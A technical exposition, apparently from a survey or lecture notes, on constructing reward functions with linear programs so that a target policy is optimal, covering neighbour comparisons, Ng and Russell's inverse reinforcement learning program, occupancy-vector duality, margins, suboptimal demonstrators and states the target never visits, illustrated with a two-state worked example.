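The left side of the second inequality is at most 1 + 1/3 + 2/3 = 2. It reaches 2 only when R(y,b) = 1 and R(x,b) = R(y,a) = −1. The first inequality then becomes −2R(x,a) ≥ ε, so ε = 2 requires R(x,a) = −1. The best margin is therefore 2, and the only reward that attains it assigns 1 to (y,b) and −1 to every other pair.

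This reward penalizes the target's own action in x as heavily as a wrong one, because ba is the competing policy that limits the margin, and raising R(x,b) would help ba more than it helps the target, bb. The policy ba keeps returning to x and uses (x,b) with weight 4/3, while bb uses it once.

Policy aa was not on the list. Its start value is 2R(x,a) = −2, and the target's is −1 + 1 = 0, so the target beats it by 2, as the lemma guarantees. We can also trace this gain one switch at a time. Under aa, both states have value −2. Switching x to b has an advantage of −1 + (1/2)(−2) + 2 = 0, so the resulting policy, ba, also has a start value of −2. Switching the action in y then gives the target and raises the start value by 2.

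The obvious alternative is an indicator reward, which is 1 for each of the target's actions and −1 for all others. It gives start values of 2 for bb, 4/3 − 2/3 = 2/3 for ba, and −2 for aa and ab, so the margin is only 4/3.

| | Reward from the program | Indicator reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over ab | 2 | 4 |
| Lead over ba | 2 | 4/3 |
| Lead over aa | 2 | 4 |
| Loss from taking a once in x | 1 | 2 |
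| Loss from taking a once in y | 3 | 2 |

The last two rows are the advantages with their signs reversed, and the indicator reward does better by that measure. Its smallest one-step loss is 2, the highest possible within the bounds, because the loss in x equals (1/2)R(x,b) + (1/2)R(y,b) − R(x,a), which cannot exceed 2. The program's reward has a smallest loss of 1. So writing the short list as comparisons with neighbours or as conditions on advantages gives the same answer about which targets can win, but leads to different rewards once a margin is added. A designer who wants a lead in start value is better served by comparisons with neighbours. A designer concerned that a learning agent will misjudge a single action, as in Sowerby and colleagues' experiments with Q-learning, has more reason to require every advantage to be at most −δ and maximise δ. That program is also linear and the same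 size.

Both versions take little computation to set up. The neighbour version needs the occupancy vectors of the target and its neighbours. For 100 states and 4 actions, that means solving 301 systems of equations, which takes roughly a third of a second at the speed assumed earlier. The advantage version needs one matrix inverse.

### Changing an existing reward as little as possible

The reduction affects only the constraints, so it also works with other objectives. Rakhsha and colleagues start from an existing reward and look for the closest one under which the target beats every rival by a fixed ε. They measure distance with a norm, such as the sum of the sizes of the changes, the square root of the sum of their squares, or the largest single change. Norms are convex functions and the constraints are linear, so the problem is convex, which means that any solution that cannot be improved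 by a small adjustment is the best one overall. If the norm is the sum or the largest change, the problem is again a linear program. Convexity depends on the environment being fixed. If the designer can also change the transition probabilities, the visits become unknowns that multiply the unknown rewards, and Rakhsha and colleagues note that the problem is then no longer convex in general.

A solution always exists when the rewards have no bounds, and one can write it down without a solver. Leave the target's own rewards alone. The neighbour that takes a in s uses the pair (s,a) with weight m(s,a), and neither the target nor any other neighbour uses that pair. Cutting R(s,a) by c therefore lowers this one neighbour's start value by c × m(s,a) and affects nothing else on the short list. The necessary cut is

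> (neighbour's start value − target's start value + ε) / m(s,a),

or 0 if this number is negative.

In the earlier example, the reward was 1 for (x,a) and 0 elsewhere, and it had to change so that ba would beat every other policy by at least 1. The neighbours of ba are aa and bb. Under the original reward, aa has value 2 and ba has value 0. Policy aa visits x with weight 2, so the cut to R(x,a) is (2 − 0 + 1)/2 = 3/2. Policy bb also has value 0 and visits y with weight 1, so the cut to R(y,b) is (0 − 0 + 1)/1 = 1. The cuts total 2.5 and match the solution that the earlier argument showed to have the smallest total change.

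In general the formula gives only an upper limit on how much the rewards must change. If we measure a change by its largest single entry, the formula's answer has size 3/2 here. Changing R(x,a) by −3/4, R(x,b) and R(y,a) by +3/4 each, and R(y,b) by −1/4 achieves the same margin with a change half that size, because it raises the target's rewards as well as lowering the others. Rakhsha and colleagues also prove a lower limit for average rewards, α/2 times the largest cut, where α is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two state-action pairs. If two pairs never lead to the same state, α is 0 and the lower limit is uninformative.

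### Ng and Russell's program

The one-action test is much older than the neighbour lemma. Ng and Russell based their 2000 linear program for a known policy on it, with rewards that depend only on the state. To write their condition in matrix form, let R be the vector of state rewards, and let P_a be the matrix whose row for state s lists the probabilities of the next state after action a. Let P_target be the same matrix, but with each row using the target policy's action in that state.

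The target's state values satisfy V = R + γP_target V. Solving for V gives

> V = (I − γP_target)^(-1) R,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is below 1, and its entry in row s and column s′ is the discounted number of visits the target makes to s′ when it begins in s. The identity has a matrix form built from the same kind of inverse: in *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026), the differences between two policies' values from all states at once equal (I − γP)^(-1) times the vector of one-step gains, where P belongs to the policy that supplies the visits.

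Taking a once in s is worth R(s) plus γ times row s of P_a V. Since R(s) is the same for every action, it cancels from the comparison, and so does the factor γ. The target's action is at least as good as a in every state when P_target V ≥ P_a V, row by row. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

> (P_target − P_a)(I − γP_target)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Each action contributes one row per state. Rows in which a is the target's action are trivially 0, which leaves the same |S| × (|A| − 1) inequalities.

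For bb in the example, both rows of P_target are (0, 1), and the inverse has rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), so V(x) = R(x) + R(y) and V(y) = 2R(y). Action a leads to x from both states, so the condition in both rows is V(y) − V(x) ≥ 0, or R(y) ≥ R(x). For ba, the condition in x is V(y) ≥ V(x) and the condition in y is V(x) ≥ V(y). Since V(y) − V(x) = (2/3)(R(y) − R(x)), only equal rewards satisfy both. These results match the comparison of all the policies, in which bb could win with state rewards but ba could not.

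Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this geometrically. Each inequality has a vector of coefficients, and a suitable reward is a direction that has a positive dot product with all of them. Such a direction exists exactly when the origin lies outside the convex hull of the coefficient vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them. Under such a reward, the target is the only optimal policy. For bb, both vectors are (−1, 1), so the origin is outside the hull. For ba, they are (−2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −2/3), so the origin is inside the hull, halfway between them. Komanduru and Honorio also list a case in which no nonzero reward makes the target even tie for best. As long as the transition probabilities add up to 1, that case cannot occur, because any nonzero constant reward satisfies every inequality with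 equality.

The all-zero reward also satisfies the conditions, so Ng and Russell needed an objective to choose among the solutions. For each state, the smallest left-hand side over the actions other than the target's is the gap between the target's action and the next best one, divided by γ. The program maximises the sum of these minimums over all states, minus a penalty of λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values, with every reward between −R_max and R_max. The penalty favours simple rewards by encouraging a reward vector that is nonzero in only a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains.

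The "smallest of several" and the absolute values are not linear, but both have a standard fix. The linear program includes one extra unknown t(s) per state, which can be no larger than any of that state's gaps, and maximises the sum of the t(s). Maximising the sum raises each t(s) to the smallest gap. Similarly, a second unknown per state, at least as large as both R(s) and −R(s), replaces the absolute value in the penalty.

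The objective adds up the gaps, whereas the margin ε puts a lower bound on the smallest one. A solution can therefore have a tie in one state if it has wide gaps in others. The target policy is then optimal, but perhaps not uniquely, and an optimal agent may follow a different one. Ng and Russell wanted a plausible explanation of observed behaviour, for which a few ties do little harm. A designer who needs the target to be the only optimal policy should add a minimum gap to the constraints.

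Zhu and colleagues prove that above a certain λ, the penalty makes the all-zero reward the best solution. For bb, the objective is 2(R(y) − R(x)) − λ(|R(x)| + |R(y)|). With R_max = 1 and λ below 2, the solution is R(x) = −1 and R(y) = 1. Above 2, the penalty on any nonzero reward exceeds what that reward adds to the first term, so the program returns zeros and all four policies tie. Zhu and colleagues recommend finding the threshold by repeated halving and setting λ just below it, which gives the simplest reward that isn't all zeros.

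They also tested the program on a 16 × 16 grid with five actions and a 10% chance of a random move. A full list would have about 10¹⁷⁹ policies. The one-action test needs 1,024 inequalities, and the program given to the solver has 2,560, including the bounds and the inequalities that define the t(s). Solving it took 1.65 seconds on a desktop processor. The optimal policy under the resulting reward matched the target in 94% of states. Since the constraints require the target to be optimal, the mismatches in the other 6% must come from ties or numerical error. Ties seem likely because the constraints allow gaps of 0.

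Komanduru and Honorio avoid ties by requiring every left-hand side to be at least 1 and minimising the sum of the rewards' absolute values. Their version also tolerates errors in the transition probabilities. Suppose that some reward whose absolute values sum to 1 satisfies every inequality built from the true probabilities with a margin of at least β. If the designer's estimate of each coefficient is off by at most β/2, the reward computed from the estimates still makes the target optimal in the true environment. For bb, the reward R(x) = −1/2 and R(y) = 1/2 gives β = 1, so the coefficients −1 and 1 may each be off by up to 1/2.

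Inequalities of this kind are still the standard formulation. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of optimisation models, presents inverse reinforcement learning as a convex program with a reward built from features. Each state-action pair has a slack variable that allows its inequality to fail by some amount. The program solves for the target's state values together with the reward, instead of inverting a matrix to eliminate them.

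## Replacing the list of policies with value variables

The one-action test expresses the target's state values as weighted sums of rewards and then checks each action against them. A linear program can instead treat the state values as unknowns and solve for them along with the reward. This also removes the list of rivals, and it works for targets without a list of neighbours, such as randomised policies. The method relies on duality. Every linear program that maximises has a matching one that minimises, and any solution that satisfies the constraints of the minimisation gives an upper limit on the maximum.

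### Two programs for finding a best policy

Suppose first that the reward is known and the best policy is not. The unknowns are the entries ρ(s,a) of an occupancy vector:

> Choose ρ to maximise Σ_(s,a) R(s,a) ρ(s,a), subject to
>
> Σ_a ρ(s,a) = [1 if s is the start state, otherwise 0] + γ Σ_(s′,a′) P(s|s′,a′) ρ(s′,a′) for every state s,
>
> ρ(s,a) ≥ 0 for every pair (s,a).

The equations are the flow constraints. They require the weight on each state to match the weight that arrives there, as in the earlier calculation of visits for a single policy. In the two-state example they are

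> ρ(x,a) + ρ(x,b) = 1 + (1/2)(ρ(x,a) + ρ(y,a))
>
> ρ(y,a) + ρ(y,b) = (1/2)(ρ(x,b) + ρ(y,b)).

Every occupancy vector satisfies the flow constraints. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, prove that every nonnegative solution is also the occupancy vector of some policy. Given a solution ρ, the policy takes action a in state s with probability ρ(s,a) divided by the sum of ρ(s,a′) over all actions a′. If that sum is 0, the policy can take any action in s. The flow equations for a fixed policy have only one solution, so ρ must be that policy's occupancy vector. Therefore |S| equations and |S||A| nonnegativity constraints describe the polytope of occupancy vectors, even though it can have exponentially many corners.

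The matching minimisation has one unknown V(s) for each state:

> Choose V to minimise V(start), subject to
>
> V(s) ≥ R(s,a) + γ Σ_(s′) P(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every pair (s,a).

V(s) is a proposed upper limit on the total reward an agent can collect starting from state s. The inequality requires V(s) to be at least the immediate reward of any action plus the discounted limit at the next state. Papers in this field usually call this value program the primal and the occupancy program the dual.

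Call the amount by which V(s) exceeds the right-hand side the slack of the pair (s,a). To see why V(start) limits every policy, multiply each pair's slack by ρ(s,a) and add up the results. In this sum, V(s) appears with the total weight on s minus the weight that arrives from other steps. By the flow constraints, that difference is 1 for the start state and 0 for every other state. What remains is

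> V(start) − ρ · R = Σ_(s,a) ρ(s,a) × slack(s,a).

The right side is never negative, so no policy can earn more than V(start). If V gives the state values of some policy, each slack is an advantage with its sign reversed, and the equation becomes the performance difference identity. The new version allows any V, even one that doesn't give the state values of any policy.

Take the reward that gave bb its widest margin, 1 for (y,b) and −1 for the other three pairs. Setting V(x) = V(y) = 2 satisfies all four inequalities and proves that no policy earns more than 2. That is true but not very informative. A better choice is V(x) = 0 and V(y) = 2:

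| Pair | V(s) | Reward plus half of V at the next state | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x,a) | 0 | −1 + 0 = −1 | 1 |
| (x,b) | 0 | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 |
| (y,a) | 2 | −1 + 0 = −1 | 3 |
| (y,b) | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 |

Therefore, no policy can earn more than V(x) = 0 from the start. Policy bb earns −1 + 1 = 0, so it is optimal. V is called a certificate because anyone can use it to confirm this by checking four inequalities, without knowing how the solver found it.

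An optimal policy always has such a certificate. Policy iteration always ends at a policy for which no action has a positive advantage in any state. The values of that policy satisfy every inequality, and with these values V(start) equals the policy's start value. The lowest possible V(start) therefore equals the highest start value of any policy.

### Making the reward unknown

To construct a reward, fix the target's occupancy vector ρ^target and make both R and V unknown. The target is optimal exactly when there are numbers V(s) such that

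> V(s) ≥ R(s,a) + γ Σ_(s′) P(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every pair (s,a), and
>
> V(start) = ρ^target · R.

If such numbers exist, no policy earns more than V(start), and the target policy earns exactly V(start). Conversely, if the target is optimal, policy iteration stops at values that satisfy both conditions. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) base their method on these conditions in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback*, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* gives them in almost the same form.

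Every expression here is linear in R and V together because no unknown multiplies another. The transition probabilities that multiply V and the target's occupancy vector that multiplies R are both known. The equation already forces V(start) to its lowest possible value, so the solver does not need to minimise it.

For a reward on state-action pairs, the sizes are:

| States | Actions | Rivals in the full list | One-action inequalities | Unknowns with V | Inequalities with V |
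|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 80 | 8 | 16 | 12, plus 1 equation |
| 11 | 4 | 4,194,303 | 33 | 55 | 44, plus 1 equation |
| 100 | 4 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 300 | 500 | 400, plus 1 equation |

The version with V is slightly larger than the one-action test, but it needs no matrix inverse. Each inequality involves only one reward, the value of one state, and the values of the states that can follow it.

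The two are closely related. The identity forces the slack to be 0 on every pair that the target uses, since otherwise V(start) would exceed the target's start value. If the target visits every state, this gives one equation per state:

> V(s) = R(s, target's action) + γ × (expected V of the next state under the target's action).

Requiring this equation in all states, visited or not, gives the all-state version of the program. Its equations determine V completely, so we can solve for V and substitute. For bb they give V(y) = 2R(y,b) and V(x) = R(x,b) + R(y,b). The inequality for (x,a) is then

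> R(x,b) + R(y,b) ≥ R(x,a) + (1/2)(R(x,b) + R(y,b)),

and doubling it gives R(x,b) + R(y,b) ≥ 2R(x,a), which is the comparison of bb with its neighbour ab. The inequality for (y,a), multiplied by 2/3, becomes the comparison with ba.

The same substitution works in general. If rewards depend only on the state, it gives Ng and Russell's condition. Eliminating V from the all-state program therefore gives the one-action test.

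### A formula for every suitable reward

Solving the inequality for R instead of V gives an explicit description of the feasible reward set, the set of all rewards under which the target is optimal. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, prove that a reward makes the target optimal from every state exactly when it has the form

> R(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ_(s′) P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − z(s,a),

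where V(s) can be any number and z(s,a) is a penalty that is 0 on the target's actions and 0 or more on all others. The part built from V is the kind of reward that Batra uses to make all policies tie. Every suitable reward is thus a reward that treats all actions equally, minus penalties for departing from the target. If every penalty is positive, the target is the only optimal policy.

This formula produces suitable rewards without a solver. For bb, choosing V(x) = 0, V(y) = 2, z(x,a) = 1 and z(y,a) = 3 gives the rewards −1, −1, −1 and 1, the same as before. A deterministic target has |S| free values and |S| × (|A| − 1) penalties, which add up to |S||A|, the number of rewards. Each suitable reward corresponds to exactly one choice of V and z. A solver is still needed when the reward must also meet other conditions, such as depending only on the state or staying close to an existing reward.

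The formula also shows how errors in the transition probabilities affect the reward. If V and z stay fixed and estimates replace the true probabilities, each reward changes by γ times the error in the expected V of the next state. For example, if the designer believes b leads from x to y only 90% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent in x, the expected V of the next state drops from 2 to 1.8, and R(x,b) changes from −1 to −0.9. Metelli and colleagues use this argument to bound the distance between the true and estimated feasible reward sets. A small change in the reward can still change which policy is optimal if the penalties are close to 0, so this bound is a better guarantee for rewards with a margin.

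*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* gives the geometric interpretation. At a corner of a polytope, the normal cone is the set of directions in which no other point of the polytope lies farther out. A policy's start value is the dot product of its occupancy vector with the reward, so the rewards that make the target policy optimal are the directions in the normal cone at the target's occupancy vector.

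V and z are the coefficients that build this cone. Each flow equation contributes its coefficient vector multiplied by V(s), which can be positive or negative. Each sign condition ρ(s,a) ≥ 0 that holds with equality at the target contributes a penalty z(s,a). In a state the target never visits, every action has zero occupancy, so even the target's own action can have a penalty. The cone therefore allows more rewards there than the formula for optimality from every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* also proves that a reward in the interior of the feasible set makes a deterministic target's occupancy vector the only optimal one. On the boundary of the set, another vector can tie with it.

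### Excluding rewards that make everything tie

The all-zero reward lies in every normal cone, so it still satisfies the conditions, with V = 0. The 2026 paper requires the rewards to be nonnegative and add up to 1, which excludes the all-zero reward but still allows the constant reward 1/(|S||A|).

Kim and colleagues therefore choose among the feasible rewards by maximising the lead over a baseline policy that the designer expects to be worse, as does the 2026 paper. This adds no constraints, but it guarantees a lead over only one policy. Suppose the target is bb, the baseline is aa and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The largest lead is 4, which requires R(x,b) = R(y,b) = 1 and R(x,a) = −1. R(y,a) does not affect the lead, because neither policy uses that pair. If the solver sets it to 1, ba also earns 2 and ties with the target.

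A uniformly random baseline works better here. It uses every state-action pair, so raising R(y,a) would reduce the target policy's lead over it. The solution is then the indicator reward from the earlier comparison, with a margin of 4/3 rather than 2.

A more reliable method adds the margin to the inequalities themselves. Choose a number l(s,a) for each pair, with 0 on the pairs that the target uses, and require

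> V(s) ≥ R(s,a) + l(s,a) + γ Σ_(s′) P(s′|s,a) V(s′),

while keeping V(start) = ρ^target · R. Each slack is now at least l(s,a), so by the identity every policy π trails the target by at least ρ^π · l.

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, introduced this approach to teach robots to plan routes from example paths. They wanted the example to beat every alternative by an amount that depends on how different the alternative is, measured by a loss for each state-action pair. In the notation used here, the requirement is

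> ρ^target · R ≥ ρ^π · R + ρ^π · l for every policy π.

This is the exponential list again, with a different margin for each rival. Ratliff and colleagues shorten it in two steps:

1. The target beats every rival by the required amount if it beats the largest right-hand side. That is the highest start value in the same environment with reward R + l, so one inequality with a maximum replaces the whole list.
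2. By duality, this maximum equals the lowest V(start) that satisfies the value inequalities for R + l. The target's start value is at least that minimum exactly when some V satisfies the inequalities and has V(start) no higher than the target's start value. The solver can look for such a V along with the reward.

If the target uses no pair with a positive loss, V(start) cannot be lower than the target's start value, so this condition is the same as the equation above. In the example, a loss of 1 for action a in both states requires bb to beat aa and ab by 2 each, and ba by 2/3.

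Different losses produce the two kinds of margin discussed earlier. If the target visits every state, setting l(s,a) = δ for every action other than the target's requires every advantage to be at most −δ. Setting l(s,a) = ε/m(s,a), where m(s,a) is again the neighbour's visits to s, gives the target a lead of ε in start value over each neighbour, and so over every rival. For bb the visits are 2 and 2/3, so the slacks of 1 and 3 give leads of 2 × 1 = 2 and (2/3) × 3 = 2. The value program therefore finds the same best margin as the list of neighbours.

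Ratliff and colleagues build rewards from features and minimise the sum of squared feature weights, which makes their problem a quadratic program. A solution can violate an example's margin for a penalty, which is necessary when no combination of the features makes the example optimal. When there are several training environments, they share the feature weights, but each has its own V. The number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs and training examples. Ratliff and colleagues still solved their larger problems with an iterative method that repeatedly calls a fast route planner, because they expected the quadratic program to be at least as hard to solve as the linear program for planning in a single environment.

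### Randomised and imperfect targets

The conditions involve the target only through its occupancy vector, so the target does not have to be deterministic. For example, the policy that chooses a or b with equal probability in x and always chooses b in y has the occupancy vector (2/3, 2/3, 0, 2/3). The slack must be 0 on all three pairs it uses, so a and b must be equally good in x. A reward of −1 for (y,a) and 1 for the other pairs, with V(x) = V(y) = 2, meets the conditions. The deterministic policies ab and bb then tie with the target, as they must under any reward that makes it optimal, so a randomised target of this kind cannot have a positive margin over every deterministic rival.

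The same conditions can describe policies that are only close to optimal. Replacing the equation with

> V(start) − ρ^k · R ≤ ε_k

requires demonstrator k to be within ε_k of the best policy. With several demonstrators, the program needs one such inequality for each but only one set of value variables. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* proves this from the fact that the lowest possible V(start) depends on the reward and not on the demonstrator, so the V that attains it serves for all of them.

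If one demonstrator is known to be optimal, near-optimal ones also limit the penalties for departing from it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) requires each additional demonstrator's total discounted penalty to stay within a known bound from every starting state. Suppose that bb is optimal and aa is at most 1 worse. From x, aa collects the penalty z(x,a) with weight 2, so 2z(x,a) ≤ 1. From y, it collects z(y,a) once and z(x,a) with a total weight of 1, so z(x,a) + z(y,a) ≤ 1. The earlier penalties of 1 and 3 violate both conditions. The optimal demonstrator's actions alone cannot establish such limits, because they show which choices are best but not how much worse the others are. A designer could use the same constraints to keep a fallback policy nearly as good as the target.

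The 2026 paper studies what a designer can recover without any optimal demonstrator. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of feasible rewards, and it shrinks the set exactly when some reward still in it makes the new demonstrator worse than its declared bound allows. The paper also proves that the truly optimal policy is nearly optimal under every remaining reward if some weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancy vectors is close to that policy's occupancy vector and the average of their bounds, with the same weights, is small. This result assumes that the declared bounds are correct.

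Its tabular experiment uses a 20 × 20 grid with five actions and 20 one-way shortcut portals. Listing every policy would require roughly 10²⁷⁹ entries, whereas the linear program has 2,000 unknown rewards and 400 value variables. Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps, γ was 0.95, and the declared bound was 0.1 for all demonstrators. In one case, demonstrator k knew the first k portals, so the last demonstrator was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal. The comparison method was maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a particular probability formula to model demonstrators as choosing better actions more often, and fits the reward to all the data at once.

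The table shows how far the truly optimal policy falls short of the best policy under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Linear program | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Linear program | 0.389 | 0.043 |
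| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second case is more surprising, because every demonstrator remained poor while the recovered reward became nearly right. A small example in the paper helps explain the difference. One demonstrator almost always picks the better of two actions and has a tight bound, while many others always pick the worse action and have a bound so loose that it excludes nothing. The poor demonstrators have no effect on the linear program's result, but the maximum-entropy fit favours the worse action because most demonstrators pick it. One weakness of the score is that a constant reward would get a perfect 0, since every policy is optimal under it. The experiment avoids this by maximising the demonstrators' lead over a baseline policy.

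### Occupancy vectors estimated from data

The 2024 paper covers the case where the demonstrator's policy and environment are known only from recorded trajectories. Kim and colleagues replace the demonstrator's occupancy vector and the transition probabilities with estimates, loosen the flow constraints, and allow a small gap ε_g between the limit on start values and the demonstrator's start value. The program remains linear with these changes. Given N trajectories of H steps, the demonstrator is close to optimal with high probability, and most of the error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

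One part of the error, (1 + B)γ^H, comes from cutting off each trajectory after H steps. Here B is at least 1 and limits how much more often a rival policy may use a state-action pair than the demonstrator does. In the paper's experiments γ is 0.95 and H is 20, so this term is at least 0.72, while start values range only from −1 to 1. Even with B = 1, reducing it below 0.01 would take 104 steps. The theorem therefore explains little of what happened in those experiments.

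The data also cannot constrain actions that the demonstrator never takes. The paper multiplies each inequality by the estimated frequency of its pair, so an unused pair leaves only 0 ≥ 0. A reward of −1 on every pair that a deterministic demonstrator uses and 0 on the rest can satisfy these constraints, although the demonstrator then earns the lowest possible amount. A designer who knows the transition probabilities can avoid this by keeping the unscaled inequality for every pair.

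The experiments used random environments with 10 states and two actions, with 200 runs for each sample size. In every state, the true reward was 1.0 for one action and 0.9 for the other, and the demonstrator chose the better action 52% of the time. For the basic program, two thirds of the trajectories came from the demonstrator and the rest from a uniformly random baseline. Kim and colleagues measured the distance between the optimal occupancy vectors under the true and recovered rewards. The linear program generally did better than a maximum-likelihood method, and a tighter gap of 0.001/√N worked better than 0.01/√N. Adding human comparisons of pairs of trajectories improved the results further. The environments were small, and the same action was best in every state regardless of the transitions, so the true task required no planning.

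### Solving for a policy instead of a reward

Syed and colleagues use the occupancy program for a related problem, apprenticeship learning, in which the goal is a policy at least as good as a demonstrator's under an unknown reward. They assume that the true reward is a weighted average of k known rewards R_1 to R_k. Let E_i be the demonstrator's start value under R_i. The program is

> Choose ρ and B to maximise B, subject to
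>
> ρ · R_i − E_i ≥ B for i = 1 to k, and the flow constraints with ρ ≥ 0.

If a policy's value exceeds the demonstrator's by at least B under each of the k rewards, it also does so under any weighted average of them. An earlier algorithm by Syed and Schapire treated the problem as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the weights, with a payoff table whose size grew exponentially with the number of states. The flow constraints remove the need for that table. The program returns an occupancy vector, and dividing each entry by the total occupancy of its state gives a policy, which may be randomised.

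Although the program finds a policy, its dual constructs a reward. The dual has value variables and a weight w_i for each known reward:

> Choose V and w to minimise V(start) − Σ_i w_i E_i, subject to
>
> V(s) ≥ Σ_i w_i R_i(s,a) + γ Σ_(s′) P(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every pair (s,a),
>
> w_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i w_i = 1.

The program with value variables finds the weighted average of the known rewards under which the demonstrator is closest to optimal. If the minimum gap is 0, that average makes the demonstrator optimal, though perhaps not uniquely. The minimum gap equals the best B, so if no average makes the demonstrator optimal, the occupancy program finds a policy that beats the demonstrator under every known reward.

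In grid worlds, Syed and colleagues timed how long each method took to find a policy worth at least 95% of the demonstrator's value. On a 48 × 48 grid with 2,304 known rewards, the linear program took 11 seconds, and the fastest version of the earlier algorithm took 1,128. On a 256 × 256 grid with 64 known rewards, the times were 589 and 1,470 seconds.

The program did less well in a driving simulator where the demonstrator was not optimal for the true reward. One demonstrator drove fast but often collided or left the road. With the true weights drawn at random, this demonstrator's average value was 8.25, compared with 8.84 for the linear program's policy and 9.83 for the earlier algorithm's. The ranking was the same for two other demonstrators. Syed and colleagues suggest that when several policies beat the demonstrator, the linear program does not choose well among them.

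## States that the target policy never visits

The one-action test is exact when the target policy visits every state, but many useful policies don't. A policy that takes one route through a maze never enters the other passages, so its actions there don't affect its start value, and the designer may not care what they are. If the designer compares only start values, the test can accept a reward under which some other policy does far better.

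### Two changes that pay only together

Take the two-state example without failures, where a leads to x, b leads to y and the agent starts in x. Let the target be aa, which never leaves x, and set R(x,a) = 1, R(y,b) = 10 and the other two rewards to 0. (Dividing everything by 10 would bring these rewards within the usual bounds without changing the ranking.)

| Policy | Changed from aa in | Start value |
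|---|---|---|
| aa | – | 2 |
| ba | x | 0 |
| ab | y | 2 |
| bb | x and y | 10 |

Neither neighbour of aa earns more than aa, yet bb earns five times as much.

The performance difference identity explains why. The state values of aa are 2 in x and 1 in y, so b has an advantage of −3/2 in x and 19/2 in y. Policy ab chooses b in y but never visits y, so its gain is 0 × 19/2 = 0. Policy bb visits each state once, so its gain is −3/2 + 19/2 = 8. Switching to b only in x lowers the return, but it takes the agent to y, where switching to b raises the return.

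Checking the advantage in every state would have revealed the problem, because 19/2 is positive. Policy iteration does check every state. Starting from aa, it first changes the action in y, giving ab, which raises the value of y from 1 to 20 but leaves the start value at 2. It then changes the action in x, which raises the start value to 10. In a proof about sets of acceptable policies, Abel and colleagues assume that single changes can lead from any policy to an optimal one, with a strict improvement each time, but the change from aa to ab does not improve the start value.

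Deleting y from the environment would not help, since the rivals can still go there.

### Why a strict margin rejects every reward

The basic program requires aa to beat ab by a positive margin ε. The two policies have the same occupancy vector, so this constraint becomes 0 ≥ ε for every reward and can't be satisfied. The program therefore finds no reward that works for aa, although a reward of 1 for (x,a) and −1 for everything else puts aa 4 ahead of both policies that leave x.

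Abel and colleagues present a case like this as a task that no reward can express. They connect it to an axiom proposed by Pitis (2019), which rules out preferences between policies that differ only in an unreachable state. Their conclusion is reasonable if the designer really prefers aa to ab. More often the designer wants the agent to stay in x and has specified an action for y only because a policy needs one for every state.

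Deleting the comparisons that reduce to 0 ≥ ε and keeping the rest does not guarantee that the target policy is optimal. For aa, only the comparison with ba remains. The reward above satisfies it with a margin of 2, even though aa is worse than bb by 8. A program that minimizes the change to an existing reward would therefore leave this one unchanged.

Some ties are harmless. In the textbook grid, giving each of the two cells that end the episode a single action removes the duplicates.

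### Making sure that the target goes everywhere

Rakhsha and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every policy visits every state. They also study designers who can alter the transition probabilities, and require each probability to keep at least a fixed positive fraction of its original value. No transition can then disappear, so every policy can still reach every state. Their neighbour lemma needs only the target policy to visit every state, but aa does not.

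A designer could make the condition true by starting the agent in a random state. Abel and colleagues note that this requires no new theory, because an extra start state whose actions all lead to the chosen mix of states has the same effect. Suppose the agent starts in y in 1% of runs and in x otherwise. Policies aa and ab no longer tie, and the reward with the 10 fails the test. But the lead of aa over ab is now 1% of the difference between their values from y, which is

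> R(x,a) + R(y,a) − 2R(y,b).

With rewards between −1 and 1, this difference is at most 4, so the margin can't exceed 0.04, and the designer has made an irrelevant action the one that limits it.

### Requiring optimality from every state

Another option is to keep the environment and apply the advantage conditions in all states, visited or not. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this definition for problems with a fixed number of steps. A strict version should apply the strict inequality to advantages rather than values, requiring every action other than the target's to have a negative advantage. Requiring aa to have a strictly higher value than ab from every state would still fail, because the two policies have the same value from x.

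These conditions never accept a bad reward, but they reject some good ones. Suppose the reward is 1 for staying put, at (x,a) and (y,b), and 0 for moving. From the start, aa earns 2, bb earns 1 and ba earns 0, so staying in x is best. But in y, b has an advantage of 1 + 1/2 − 1 = 1/2, so the all-state conditions reject the reward. If this were the existing reward, a designer using these conditions would have to change it by at least 1/2 in total, for instance by lowering R(y,b) to 1/2, even though the target policy never visits y.

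The loss is larger if the reward can depend only on the state. Let the target be ab, which also stays in x. With R(x) = 1 and R(y) = −1, it earns 2, while ba earns 2/3 and bb earns 0. But requiring ab to be optimal from both states forces R(x) ≥ R(y), because ab stays in x, and R(y) ≥ R(x), because it also stays in y. Only constant rewards satisfy both conditions, and under those every policy ties. If the designer had specified aa instead, which behaves identically from the start state, any reward with R(x) ≥ R(y) would have been allowed.

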